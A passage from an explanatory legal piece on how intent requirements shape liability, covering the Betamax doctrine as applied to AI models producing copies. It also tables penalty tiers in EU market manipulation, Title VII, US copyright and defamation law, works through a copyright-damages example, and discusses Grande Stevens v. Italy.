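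Requiring intent here protects products with many lawful uses. The Court relied on its 1984 ruling about the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films for sale or to record a programme and watch it later. That reason still applies to companies, and to AI models when a user deliberately asks for a copy. It is weaker when the model supplies a copy that nobody requested, because the Betamax recorded only what its owner set it to record.

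### Heavier penalties for a guilty mind

Several of these areas keep intent for the more severe consequences and require less for the milder ones.

| Rule | Consequences with little or no proof of a mental state | Consequences with proof of a more culpable mental state |
|---|---|---|
| EU market manipulation | Fines, with a maximum for companies of at least €15 million or 15% of turnover | Prison for individuals in serious intentional cases, with a maximum of at least four years |
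| US employment discrimination under Title VII | Back pay and orders to change the practice | Compensatory and punitive damages as well |
| US copyright infringement | $750 to $30,000 per work, if the owner chooses statutory damages | Up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement |
| US defamation of a private person on a public issue | Compensation for actual harm, if the speaker was negligent | Presumed and punitive damages for actual malice |

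If a developer directly infringed the copyright in 100 illustrations, for example, it could owe the illustrators between $75,000 and $3 million without any proof that it meant to infringe, even if nobody foresaw the copying. The maximum would rise to $15 million only if the infringement were proved wilful.

A severe administrative fine can also be treated as criminal for some purposes. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights treated Italian fines for market manipulation as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, although they were administrative under Italian law. The court based this on the nature of the offence and the size of the possible penalties. The defendants therefore had the right to the procedural protections of a criminal case, but the ruling didn't require regulators to prove intent.
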